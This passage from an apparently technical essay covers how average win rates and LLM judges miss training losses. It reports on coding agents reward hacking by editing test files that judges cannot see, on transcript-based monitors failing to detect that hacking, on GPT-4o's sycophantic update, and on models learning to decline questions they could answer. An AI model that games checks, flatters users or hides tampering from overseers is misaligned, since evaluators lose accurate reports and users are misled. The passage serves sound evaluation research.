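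Yue and Vance also tested a setting where the judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Llama scored between 81 and 82, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51%, but it still declined to answer 42% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. The loss was 38% with a second judge at the equivalent setting, and only 3% and 7% with two others. The 42% is an average, and losses in individual runs with the first judge ranged from 10% to 68%.

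The win rate could therefore have stayed above 50% even if the model had lost a large part of the category. The judge would probably have decided those comparisons correctly, since a judge that rates "Rome" at 0.96 should prefer it to "I don't know", but there would have been too few of them to change the average noticeably. If the test prompts had the same mix as the training questions, losing all twelve known capitals would have lowered the win rate by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error on 750 prompts even if only a quarter of the comparisons had a winner.

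Reporting by category would have revealed the losses only with the right categories. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score the starting model's most consistent answers before training and counting rejections for each kind of question. Under the strict judges, this count predicted reasonably well which of ten kinds of question Llama would decline most. But "capital" had the lowest rejection rate of the ten, 18%, because most of its questions were about familiar countries, and the low rate hid the questions about former states.

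Another proposal is to replace the judge. For each training question, the untrained policy generated 32 answers, and the most common one counted as correct if it appeared at least 20 times. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with an answer key, and lost only about a tenth of the former-state capitals. The method suits short answers that can match exactly, and it needs a small labelled sample to set the threshold.

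We don't know whether judges pass on such doubts in open-ended writing. One experiment on a different refusal task could not test this because the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

### Prompts that never trigger the exploit

The quality check can also miss a behaviour that none of its prompts trigger. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 805 prompts has a 45% chance of containing no example of it. If the behaviour appears only in a setting the check never uses, adding more prompts of the same kind won't reveal it.

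OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The problem came to light through people rather than a failing evaluation: users complained about the model's overfamiliar manner, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a count.

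OpenAI found the cause by breaking the results down by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers with the prompt. An exploit that starts in one setting can therefore spread to ordinary use, where it is harder to trace.

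The remedy is a targeted test, with prompts written to bring out a known weakness of the reward. For a precision reward, these could be questions about obscure people, where filler claims raise the reward most. For a reward with checkable constraints, they could be trap prompts like those of Guo and colleagues. Yue and Vance noticed that judges doubted former states, so they listed 270 of them by hand. Testing on this list revealed a loss that had been only faintly visible in twelve training questions. They also suspected a problem with questions asking which country a place is in, and tested it on 2,569 new questions. Llama policies trained with strict judges declined to answer 83% of the country questions they had known best, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections.

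A targeted test finds only what someone suspects. Nobody would have written one for goblins before the complaints.

### What the judge cannot check or see

Some losses occur on the test prompts, but the judge cannot recognise them. The simplest example is the fluent false claims described earlier. At their default setting, the four judges that Yue and Vance studied most closely accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers. After training with one of these judges, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

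A test on questions with known answers, scored against an answer key instead of by a judge, can detect losses that an average win rate does not show. Someone still has to check the key. On one dataset, the key that Yue and Vance used rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit accepted, often because the wording differed. A Llama model trained with that key declined to answer 70% of new questions.

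Coding agents create a harder problem because they may also edit files or run commands, and a judge that compares only the finished programs is not shown these actions. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight recent models programming problems whose tests were faulty. A judge read each final program, and a separate audit recorded whether the agent had changed the test files. With ordinary instructions, Gomez counted reward hacking in 85 of 360 runs, and 35 of those involved changes to the test files. The final program may not reveal such a change and may even be correct.

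Gomez then gave the agents a way to report faulty tests and a written rule against cheating. The number of hacked runs fell to 19, of which 15 involved changed test files. The measures removed most of the cheating visible in the code, so a judge that saw only the code would have overstated the improvement. These models had already finished training, but such a judge would also miss changes to test files by a policy trained in this kind of environment.

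A judge may miss reward hacking even when it reads the agent's full transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) tested this on 40 runs, some with reward hacking and some without, by giving a model the task, transcript and outcome but no records from the host machine. The model labelled 36.4% of the runs correctly, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a transcript leaves out too much for a judge to detect hacking reliably. For example, it may show what an agent tried but not whether the attempt affected the score.

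An automatic record of changed files, kept where the agent can't alter it, is a cheaper and more reliable way to detect changes to files the agent should leave alone. The team can compare how often the policy and the starting model change those files, without needing a judge to interpret the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

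The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the model did well on the company's evaluation datasets, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions by ratings, usage and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

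These signals came from users and a broad range of evaluation datasets, so the episode is better evidence about average preferences in general than about LLM judges in particular. People often enjoy agreement, and the serious harm probably fell in a small share of conversations, such as those with someone in distress. A flattering tone could therefore win many ordinary comparisons while the most serious losses barely lowered the average win rate.

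How much the averages were to blame depends on which account is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly preferred it because users came back more often. If so, the team had identified the problem before release, and a better measurement would have helped only if it had changed management's decision.

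OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B results look good. The second promise matters more for problems that no one has thought to test for. It also gives testers' doubts a defined role in launch decisions, whereas previously the company had to weigh vague unease against favourable numbers.

### Blind human review

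Human review is the broadest remedy, since people can notice a fault that no one has listed. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the answers should appear in random order. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a small review of this kind in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined rubrics, an overall score from a judge and automatic checks. Four LLM judges and three people then compared its answers with the starting model's on 150 prompts.

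| Evaluator | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 72.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 73.7% |
| Majority of three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71.0% |

The human raters gave the trained model fewer wins than any of the judges did, but also fewer losses and many more ties. With ties counted as half a win, their win rate falls within the range of the four judges', so the lower number of wins may not mean that the judges overrated the model. The agreement is reassuring about the direction of the change, though with 150 prompts, the human win rate is uncertain by about five points either way.

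On two fifths of the prompts, the majority of reviewers saw no clear difference between the models, which a team would want to know before paying for the training or accepting a loss elsewhere. The judges' ties are not quite comparable with the reviewers', because each judge read every pair in both orders and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The reviewers were ordinary users recruited inside the organisation, so experts might have found differences that they missed. Weng and colleagues present the exercise only as a diagnostic check.

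An overall human preference is also an average. If training ruined the answers to 5% of prompts, only seven or eight of the 150 would show it, and the win rate could remain near 70%. Reviewers are more likely to find such a loss if they look for faults. A fault that affects 5% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 59, while one that affects 1% needs a sample of about 300. The team can shorten the search by choosing answers from categories where the win rate fell or where the policy's answers changed most. It should also ask reviewers to write down what bothered them, because a fault that appears once or twice will barely change the win rate.
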